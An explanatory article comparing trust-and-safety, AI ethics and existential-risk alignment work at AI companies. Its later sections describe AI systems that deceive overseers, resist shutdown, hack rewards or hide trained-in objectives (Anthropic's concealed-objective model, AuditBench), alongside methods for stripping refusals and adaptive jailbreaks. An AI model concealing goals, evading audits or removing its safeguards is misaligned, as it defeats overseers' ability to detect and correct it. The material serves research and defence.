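# Existential-risk alignment research and trust-and-safety work inside AI companies

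## Three kinds of safety work in AI companies

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ several groups whose work is called safety. Trust and safety staff write the rules for a product, build systems that detect abuse, and act against users who break the rules. AI ethics staff, called responsible AI staff at some companies, study fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems in use. Existential-risk alignment researchers, or alignment researchers for short, try to make very capable AI systems pursue what people intend, because they think a system that pursued something else could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

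The shared name causes confusion. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. All three groups would qualify. But they argue that researchers and organisations in the field often think and talk as if AI safety were narrower. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a set of slides for a Stanford course on trust and safety, quotes a quip that AI safety is "about not dying" and AI ethics "about not being evil".

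### Origins

Trust and safety comes from online shopping. The auction site eBay needed strangers to send money to each other, and in 1999 it announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" with customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the sale is complete. In 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that looked for fraud before the money moved. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues recount this history in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* and define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, often "using products the way they are designed to work". Their example is a threat sent through a messaging app that is working as intended.

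The phrase "trust and safety" spread between 1999 and 2010, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated team, and site owners deleted bad comments themselves. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter then took in so many public posts that they needed permanent staff for the work. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* explains that laws also shaped the field. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) shielded platforms from liability for users' posts while leaving them free to moderate. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive (2000) exempted hosts from liability only if they removed illegal content quickly once they knew of it. Companies set up many of their teams partly to comply with such laws, and in some companies the team still sits close to the legal department.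 Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. It adds that companies have recently fired many of these people and turned the remaining effort towards compliance paperwork.

AI ethics grew out of research and journalism on bias in automated decisions. The news organisation ProPublica's Machine Bias study drew attention to racial inequalities in the use of machine learning for pretrial detention. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) lists that study among the field's reference points. It also describes how researchers gathered first around a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, then around the conference now called FAccT, which published its first proceedings in February 2018.

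*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a paper in those proceedings, illustrates the method well. It tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and compared error rates across groups defined by gender and skin type. The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy score can hide a gap of that size if the test set includes few darker-skinned women. If they made up 5 per cent of it, an error rate of 34.7 per cent among them would add less than two percentage points to the overall error rate. Lighter-skinned people were overrepresented in the standard test sets, making up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of another.

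Measurement of this kind dominated the early FAccT conferences. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that outsized attention to quantitative fairness displaced discussion of policy and governance. The wider literature covers a broader range of concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The concerns it lists as mostly exclusive to ethics include algorithmic management of workers, environmental inequity, and automated decisions that people have no way to contest.

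Alignment research began with an argument about machines that did not yet exist. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended two theses about superintelligent agents, meaning systems that reason and plan far better than any human. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so developers cannot count on an intelligent system to arrive at decent values by itself. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists then and nobody has changed the goal. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and correction, even if it places no value on its own survival.

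Together, the two theses explain why a mistake in a system's goals might be hard to repair afterwards, but not how likely the mistake is. As Bostrom notes, orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. It gives no probability that ordinary training would produce a harmful combination.

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* traces how these ideas spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Web forums, career advice and prize competitions brought in students, some of whom later took jobs at technology companies.

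*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the field problems that machine learning researchers could test. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents, in which a system designed for a task produces harmful results that its designer did not expect. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. It may knock over a vase because that route is faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision if it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking). People cannot check every object it throws away (scalable oversight). It may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or bring habits from a factory floor into an office where they do damage (distributional shift).

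"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends with a list of related problems outside its scope, including fairness and abuse. It gives one line to abuse, which is what trust-and-safety teams work on. The paper calls research on these topics urgent and says it is likely to overlap with the research the paper covers.

### The three compared

| | Trust and safety | AI ethics | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
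| Guards against | People who use a product to cause harm, for example by fraud or child exploitation | Systems that treat groups unequally, and decisions nobody answers for | An AI system with aims its developers did not intend |
| When the harm comes | Now | Now, from systems in use | In 4 to 25 years, by Stamos's estimate |
| Typical staff | Lawyers, social scientists, engineers, former law enforcement officers, many contractors | Computer scientists, with social scientists and humanities scholars | Machine learning researchers, some of them recruited through effective altruism |
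| Methods | Written policies, automated detection, human review, account bans, safer product design | Error rates by group, audits, documentation of data and models, consultation with affected people | Experiments on training, study of models' internal workings, ways to supervise systems that are hard to check |
| Evidence of success | Less content that breaks the rules; fewer users who report harm | Smaller gaps between groups; a way to contest decisions | Good behaviour in tests of present models, as a stand-in for future ones |
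| Who outside demands it | Users, the press, legislators (the EU's Digital Services Act) | Journalists, affected groups, lawyers who invoke anti-discrimination law | Philanthropic funders, outside researchers, some governments (the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general models) |

The row on success is the least certain. Even trust and safety, which has the most data, has no agreed measure of it. In the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Iyer, who once counted policy violations at Meta, says a company can reduce the number of posts that break its bullying policy while users go on being bullied. A comment like "nice sweater" breaks no policy but can still be cruel. He would survey users instead. Alignment researchers have a harder version of this problem because the catastrophe they want to prevent has not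 happened, so there are no victims to survey.

Stamos sorts AI safety by problem and attaches a question to each, which makes his list a useful check on the table. "How are people weaponizing this?" belongs to trust and safety, and "Will we lose control?" belongs to alignment research. "What happens to society at scale?" fits AI ethics only partly, since his example is mass job loss, which reaches well beyond bias. "Does the system work correctly?" has no single column. His example is a driverless Waymo car that hits a pedestrian, which the 2016 definition of an accident covers. But a face classifier that fails on darker-skinned women doesn't work correctly either, and AI ethics researchers found that failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) starts from the 2016 problems instead, matching three of them to real-world cases and looking for what the original framework missed.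 The table is therefore better for classifying people than for classifying failures. It also leaves out AI security, the defence of models against theft and manipulation, which Stamos counts as a separate community.

### Four basic methods

Safety training follows the main training run. Annotators write or choose safe and helpful answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. Anthropic has an AI system do this kind of rating using written principles. This spares people from reading disturbing text, but any blind spot in the principles carries over to the model. Safety training can also be removed. Stamos cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a model's refusals depend on a single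 direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anyone with a copy of the model can subtract that direction in minutes on a consumer graphics card.

A classifier is a model that labels text or behaviour as allowed or not allowed. Companies run classifiers on users' prompts and on their AI models' answers, and can block either. The difficulty is deciding how strict to make them. Stamos reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both loosened restrictions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate use.

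In red-teaming, people attack a system before release to find its weaknesses. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to do this for GPT-4. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, among other things, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

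A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform dangerous tasks, such as helping to make a weapon, writing a new cyberattack, copying itself or resisting shutdown. One version measures "uplift", the difference between what a malicious person achieves with the model and without it. Red-teamers test whether someone can get past the safeguards, while capability evaluators assess how bad it would be if someone did.

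### A request for help making a pathogen

When a user asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen, a trust and safety team sees a familiar kind of product misuse. A classifier flags the prompt, the model refuses, and a reviewer looks at the account and may ban it. The team would handle a request for a phishing email in much the same way.

The other group is involved because the possible harm is so large. A company that misses some phishing can catch the culprits the next week, but a pathogen that spreads could kill a great many people, and banning the user would not undo the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. It is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic first applied its stricter tier of protections,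 which covers biological weapons, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Stamos classes biological weapons as misuse in both companies' frameworks and lists existential risk under a separate heading, so the same document governs both.

A model that helped this user would be doing what the user intended but not what its developer intended. Better alignment methods can make a model follow its developer's wishes more reliably, but someone still has to decide what those wishes are and deal with people who try to get around them. Work on pathogens is thus motivated by existential risk, but it faces the same kind of adversary as trust and safety work and uses many of the same methods. Anyone who counts staff or spending on "existential risk" has to decide whether to include it, and the totals will depend on that choice.

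### Three senses of substitution

The dispute over priorities predates today's chatbots. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) describes a "near-term" camp that called long-term concerns a distraction from real problems, and people in a "long-term" camp who thought their own problems mattered far more than everyone else's. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the first complaint the Distraction Argument, which holds that existential risk draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. The paper concludes that the two fields are complementary. Their subject matter may be, but this does not answer the complaint, because complementary teams can still compete for one budget. "Substitution" covers at least three separate claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

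Substitution in technique means that one kind of work does the other's job. A company would provide evidence for it by improving its alignment methods, dropping its abuse monitoring, and seeing no rise in abuse. Monitoring designed for human abusers would also provide evidence if it caught an AI system acting against its developers. Harm done through a model that behaves as its developers intended would be evidence against substitution. For example, a model might write a polite payment reminder that a fraudster then sends to ten thousand people. Trust and safety veterans do think that much of their experience carries over. In Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, a former TikTok employee argues that many new AI safety problems closely parallel ones her field spent two decades learning to address. She is speaking up for her own profession, however, and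 its experience could help alignment researchers without replacing them.

Substitution in resources means that one kind of work takes staff, money, computing power or management attention from the other. If one team shrinks while the other grows, the timing alone is weak evidence of substitution. Stronger evidence would be a fixed safety budget in which one team gains what the other loses, and a manager or document that links the two decisions. The claim loses support if both teams grow, both shrink, or trust and safety shrinks for unrelated reasons. For example, Frazier and colleagues discuss the layoffs at X and Meta in terms of disputes over censorship, disappointment with moderation and wider cuts across the industry, none of which involves existential risk. The same test applies when a company closes an AI ethics team.

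Substitution in public claims means that a company answers a concern about one kind of harm by pointing to its work on another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related practice among researchers, who may invoke the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. Citron and Waldman write that technology companies similarly resisted legal reform for decades by pointing to their moderation practices and the teams behind them. An AI company would be practicing substitution if it answered questions about teenagers and self-harm with its framework for catastrophic risks, or questions about loss of control with the number of accounts it had banned. If the company published separate results for each kind of work, that would be evidence against substitution, because outsiders could see whether one weakened while the other grew.

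## How a trust-and-safety team at an AI company works

Much of the work is small and urgent, such as making sure on launch day that a new image generator doesn't draw penises. That example comes from the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, which writes up a podcast interview with Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher there. The institute is for people who do trust-and-safety work on social media and other platforms. Sahar Massachi, who ran it, concluded that OpenAI's team did much the same job as the institute's members, making trade-offs and planning for users who would try to get around whatever it built. He counted alignment as the same kind of work because it also involves structure, trade-offs and incentives, but that description would fit most product design jobs, and the team's daily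 routine is a better guide to what it does.

### One case from rule to revision

Mark, an invented user, wants to win back a former girlfriend who has blocked his number. He asks a chatbot to help him write her a letter. A few days later he uploads a photo of her and asks which gym is in the background, then when it opens on Thursday. Finally he types that she will be sorry when she finds him waiting.

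Before Mark signs up, staff have written a usage policy. OpenAI's policy covers threats, intimidation, harassment, weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Such a short rule doesn't settle whether a letter to someone who has cut off contact is harassment, so reviewers need longer guidance with examples of what is and isn't allowed. In Mark's case, the guidance might permit an apology but forbid help finding the recipient.

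Staff then turn the guidance into labels that software can apply. OpenAI's transparency report for 2024 describes a moderation model that sorts text and images into categories such as harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. A question about a gym's opening hours fits none of these, even if the user is trying to find someone who does not want contact, so the team might add a label for such attempts. People label example conversations to train a classifier, and if they disagree, it learns from contradictory examples. Even the clinicians who rated chatbot answers for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

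Detection covers both what users type and what the model answers. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Mark's letter triggers none of these. His photograph may not either, although a check on the answer could catch the model naming the gym. Only the remark about waiting for her is alarming by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several.

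Real threats are rare, so many alarms are false. A trained reviewer therefore reads the flagged message along with the conversation around it, since Mark could be writing a thriller. The reviewer can dismiss the alarm, decide that the message breaks the policy, or pass the case on for closer investigation if Mark seems likely to hurt someone.

OpenAI's system sends automatic warnings for repeated minor breaches before anyone closes an account. The company says it has zero tolerance for users who seek help with violence. It bans the user, closes their other accounts and tries to block new ones. Mark therefore loses his account, and he appeals, saying that it was a thriller after all.

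OpenAI promises in its 2024 report that a person reads each appeal, and says in *Transparency and content moderation* that it reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds. Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the CVs of professional security testers, then receiving a form letter rejecting the appeal. Nobody has verified the story, but the mistake is believable because such a CV lists many of the skills that a criminal hacker would ask about.

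US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. OpenAI sets its own rule for threats of violence, and reports them to the authorities when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Mark has chosen a victim, a place and a day, so the team contacts the police. It then revises the policy, adds the label for locating people, and uses conversations like his to test whether the classifier would flag them sooner, at the photograph.

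One case shows how much can depend on the threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company banned it without telling the police. Canadian police allege that eight months later she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees had debated whether to act on her posts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Standard.

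O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that OpenAI had not referred the account because staff had seen no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account. O'Leary also disclosed that the suspect had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI will presumably also send police to some people who were only venting.

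### What a chatbot changes

On a social network, Mark's threat would have reached his former girlfriend, who could have reported it and kept it as evidence. Only Mark sees his conversation with a chatbot, so the company has to find the threat itself, by scanning private conversations with software and having staff read some of them.

User reports still exist, but they play a smaller role. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that people can report a chat that someone has shared with them, but this doesn't help with chats that nobody shared. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test in which the group reported harmful content and got a response to only one of 20 reports. Twenty reports are a small sample, and silence doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored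 them, but it leaves the person who reported the content unable to tell whether OpenAI did anything about it.

The harmful text also comes from a model that the company can retrain. OpenAI, for example, can train ChatGPT to discuss a massacre as history and leave out operational detail. The model can refuse to write text that a social network would have to delete after a user posted it. But the company also faces more legal risk than a social network, because Section 230's protection for users' posts is harder to apply to text written by the company's own model.

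Sometimes the person at risk is the user. A ban makes sense for Mark, but much less for a suicidal teenager, who would lose the conversation and might get no help in its place. For such users, the team relies on the model's answers, crisis lines and, in rare cases, a message to a parent.

### Organised abuse

Investigators handle the more skilled abusers. Anthropic (2025) says its Threat Intelligence team investigates sophisticated misuse and works with the rest of the company's Safeguards organisation to improve defences. Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their investigators' findings.

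The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described ten cases, four of which probably originated in China. Others included a suspected job scam run from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, included four case studies of covert influence operations and others of scams.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas, from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected the malware in use. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until no product detected it. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations among the targets, mostly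 in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

Another case from the same report shows a limit of account bans. Criminals who broke into companies stole their API keys, the credentials that let a program use an AI model, and used one of the keys to run further attacks for about three weeks. To the provider, the activity would have looked like a legitimate customer's. Closing the account would have stopped the attackers but also cut off the victim.

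Case counts are a poor guide to how much abuse there is. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. A separate Anthropic study analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it covered only bans with enough detail to study. Anthropic still used the patterns it found to update its classifiers, which is the last step of Mark's case on a larger scale.

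### Self-harm and emotional dependence

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first detailed estimates of users in distress. It also reported how often answers from GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, met OpenAI's own written standard before and after an update. It deliberately chose hard conversations for the test.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Answers that met the standard, before and after |
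|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

These percentages are tiny, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and 0.15 per cent of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. OpenAI cautions that the categories overlap and that small changes in measurement could shift the estimates a good deal. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since some people in any large population are in crisis in a given week.

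The improvements deserve more caution than the prevalence figures, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them both to train the model and to grade it. On the mental health test, failures fell from 73 per cent of answers to 8 per cent, a drop of almost 90 per cent. Psychiatrists and psychologists found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons have different starting points, so the figures needn't match, but the clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to what a distressed person would notice.

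Emotional dependence is harder to write a rule about, because a user who chats with a model for hours may be lonely or may just like it. OpenAI's guide covers attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, obligations or well-being, and the company trains the model to point such users back towards other people. Here the team is working against one of the product's attractions. In a lawsuit, Oregon accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to hook users with flattery and human-like speech. The suit also quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that some young people feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT about it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

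Several families have sued over deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. In that defence, OpenAI treats a child in crisis much like a user who broke the rules.

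LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that it alerted nobody. OpenAI had a parental alert system by then, but it covers only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If the system and a trained reviewer detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents without showing them the conversation.

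OpenAI made further changes in 2026. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February and announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested that version with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of the Oregon complaint. OpenAI's own tests had used different prompts and a different standard, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But a failure rate that high is hard to excuse, because pointing to a hotline is among the simplest things a model can learn.

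Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, and Oregon followed in November. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that a harmful product was safe. The complaints also cover autonomous agents that commit computer crimes (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), which adds that no court has established the allegations.

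The states suing OpenAI allege that it made itself look safe partly by pledging more computing power for safety research, a pledge they say it did not fulfill. If they are right, a promise about research helped reassure people about a consumer product that the research was not protecting. OpenAI's statement in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) focuses on the product, pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

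### The law behind the work

Legislators wrote most online-safety law for services where people post things to each other. It applies to chatbots unevenly.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires OpenAI to accept notices of illegal content and publish reports on its moderation. Platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large have heavier duties, including yearly assessments of risks to society and independent audits. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. In April 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT as a large search engine, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). The search engine category is awkward because people also use ChatGPT for things other than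 search, such as confiding in it.

The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. It requires search services and services that let users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material and of harm to children. Ofcom, the regulator, says a chatbot has these duties if it searches the web or if its users can share what it generates with each other. Services that publish pornography must check users' ages. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time and does none of these things can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to close the gap.

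Some American states have passed laws specifically on chatbots. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, along with break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. It allows people injured by a violation to sue. The October lawsuits rest mainly on older consumer-protection law, though Nebraska also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, as Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes. None of these statutes addresses catastrophic risk, which is covered by other laws on the most powerful models.

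Regulators moved quickly once the harm done with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was public. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed, and Grok posted the results in public replies. X first limited image generation to paying customers, and within days said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened another that week, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

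Foreseeing that people would use Grok to undress others in photographs required no new theory of harm. Checking Grok's outputs, or having it refuse such requests, is part of the detection step of the ordinary cycle, and X added restrictions within weeks once it had to. Regulators could also act fast because Grok was part of X, which EU and UK laws already covered, and because anyone could see the pictures. If the images had stayed in private chats, the victims might never have known about them.

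### What the numbers measure

Trust and safety teams publish the number of reports they make to child-protection authorities, the number of government requests they receive, the share of answers that meet a standard, and sometimes the number of accounts they ban. Most of these figures measure activity, so a rise in bans or government requests is ambiguous. OpenAI reported 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more crime, more users, or more police officers who know they can ask.

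These figures exclude abuse that went undetected or moved elsewhere. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could ban and count those accounts, but it could not see what the other models produced.

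A company also learns little from a ban about what the person does next. In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, a human reviewed it, and the company closed it, which would count as a success in any tally of enforcement actions.

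## How existential-risk alignment research works inside a company

Trust and safety teams can learn from past abuse, but alignment researchers want to prevent a catastrophe that nobody has seen, so they have to guess what might go wrong before they can study it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind does this. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

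For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch for harm and fix the problems they find. They reject that approach for harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, because even one such harm would be unacceptable. But researchers who act early have little evidence to go on, so their precautions may turn out to be useless or even counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

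### Misuse and misalignment at Google DeepMind

DeepMind sorts risks partly by who has bad intentions. In misuse, the adversary is a user who gets an AI system to help cause harm against the developer's wishes, such as a hacker attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give a confident answer that it knows is false but that stands up to human checking. DeepMind uses "knows" loosely enough to include a bias that the model learned in training and acts on without planning to deceive.

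Shah and colleagues leave two other kinds of risk, mistakes and structural risks, out of their plan. A system makes a mistake if, for example, it overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems affect one another and no single one is at fault. A developer can do little about these risks alone.

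To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, restricts and monitors access, and protects its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. To prevent misalignment, the company first tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals. In case that fails, it also limits the model's permissions and supervises it closely, as it would an employee who may be disloyal. Researchers call this second line of defence AI control.

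Some cases involve both misalignment and misuse, such as a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company. Progress on misalignment can also make misuse worse, because a model that reliably follows instructions could be just as reliable for someone who has stolen it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think this is avoidable in principle.

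### From an imagined failure to a tested remedy

A project often starts with a story about how training could go wrong. For example, a model rewarded for answers that raters like might learn to please the raters rather than to be right, and a much more capable model might do this so well that nobody notices. Nobody has built that more capable model yet, so researchers can't test it, but they can deliberately train the same fault into a present-day model and study it there. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists use.

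Next, the researchers need a measure, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. They try a remedy, perhaps some new training examples, and see whether the score improves. A better score may only mean that the model has learned the test, so they test the remedy again on questions they held back, in longer conversations and on larger models. If it still works, the company can use it in training its next commercial model and cite the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

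### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a planted fault in a model without being told what it was. Its researchers trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They began with invented documents about odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as for recipes that contain chocolate and for Python code with less standard naming.

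The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these preferences, and it began to act on others that appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective when asked. VentureBeat reported that Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, called this a "somewhat difficult project" that took several months.

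Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts meant to elicit the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activations into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

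Access to the weights and the data seems to have mattered, but the fourth team had neither, so its failure can't show which it needed more. The data probably helped the other teams a good deal, since it included documents about the preferences the model was exploiting. Such documents wouldn't exist for a bad objective that a model picked up by accident.

One model and four teams is also a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used example conversations to teach half the models their behaviour and invented documents to teach the other half, then trained all of them not to confess.

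An AI agent investigated the suspect model and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool had a second model write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, where training not to confess may have less effect. Tools for looking inside the model did less well overall, and one that pushed its activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

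Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool gave little advantage on models that had learned it from conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. Anthropic's 2025 model had also learned from documents, so it may have been easier to catch. Nobody knows which kind of model an accidentally misaligned one would resemble.

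### Automating the search for remedies

Once researchers can measure a fault, AI agents may be able to do much of the work of fixing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten faults:

- deception
- sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong
- power seeking
- reward hacking
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
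- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing
- privacy violations
- social bias

Social bias could as easily be on an AI ethics researcher's list, and jailbreaks are a daily concern for trust and safety.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read one another's results. The researchers did not allow the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, and they rejected any method that made the trained model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

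The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one value is zero, so an agent that made no progress on one test couldn't make up for it by doing well on the others.

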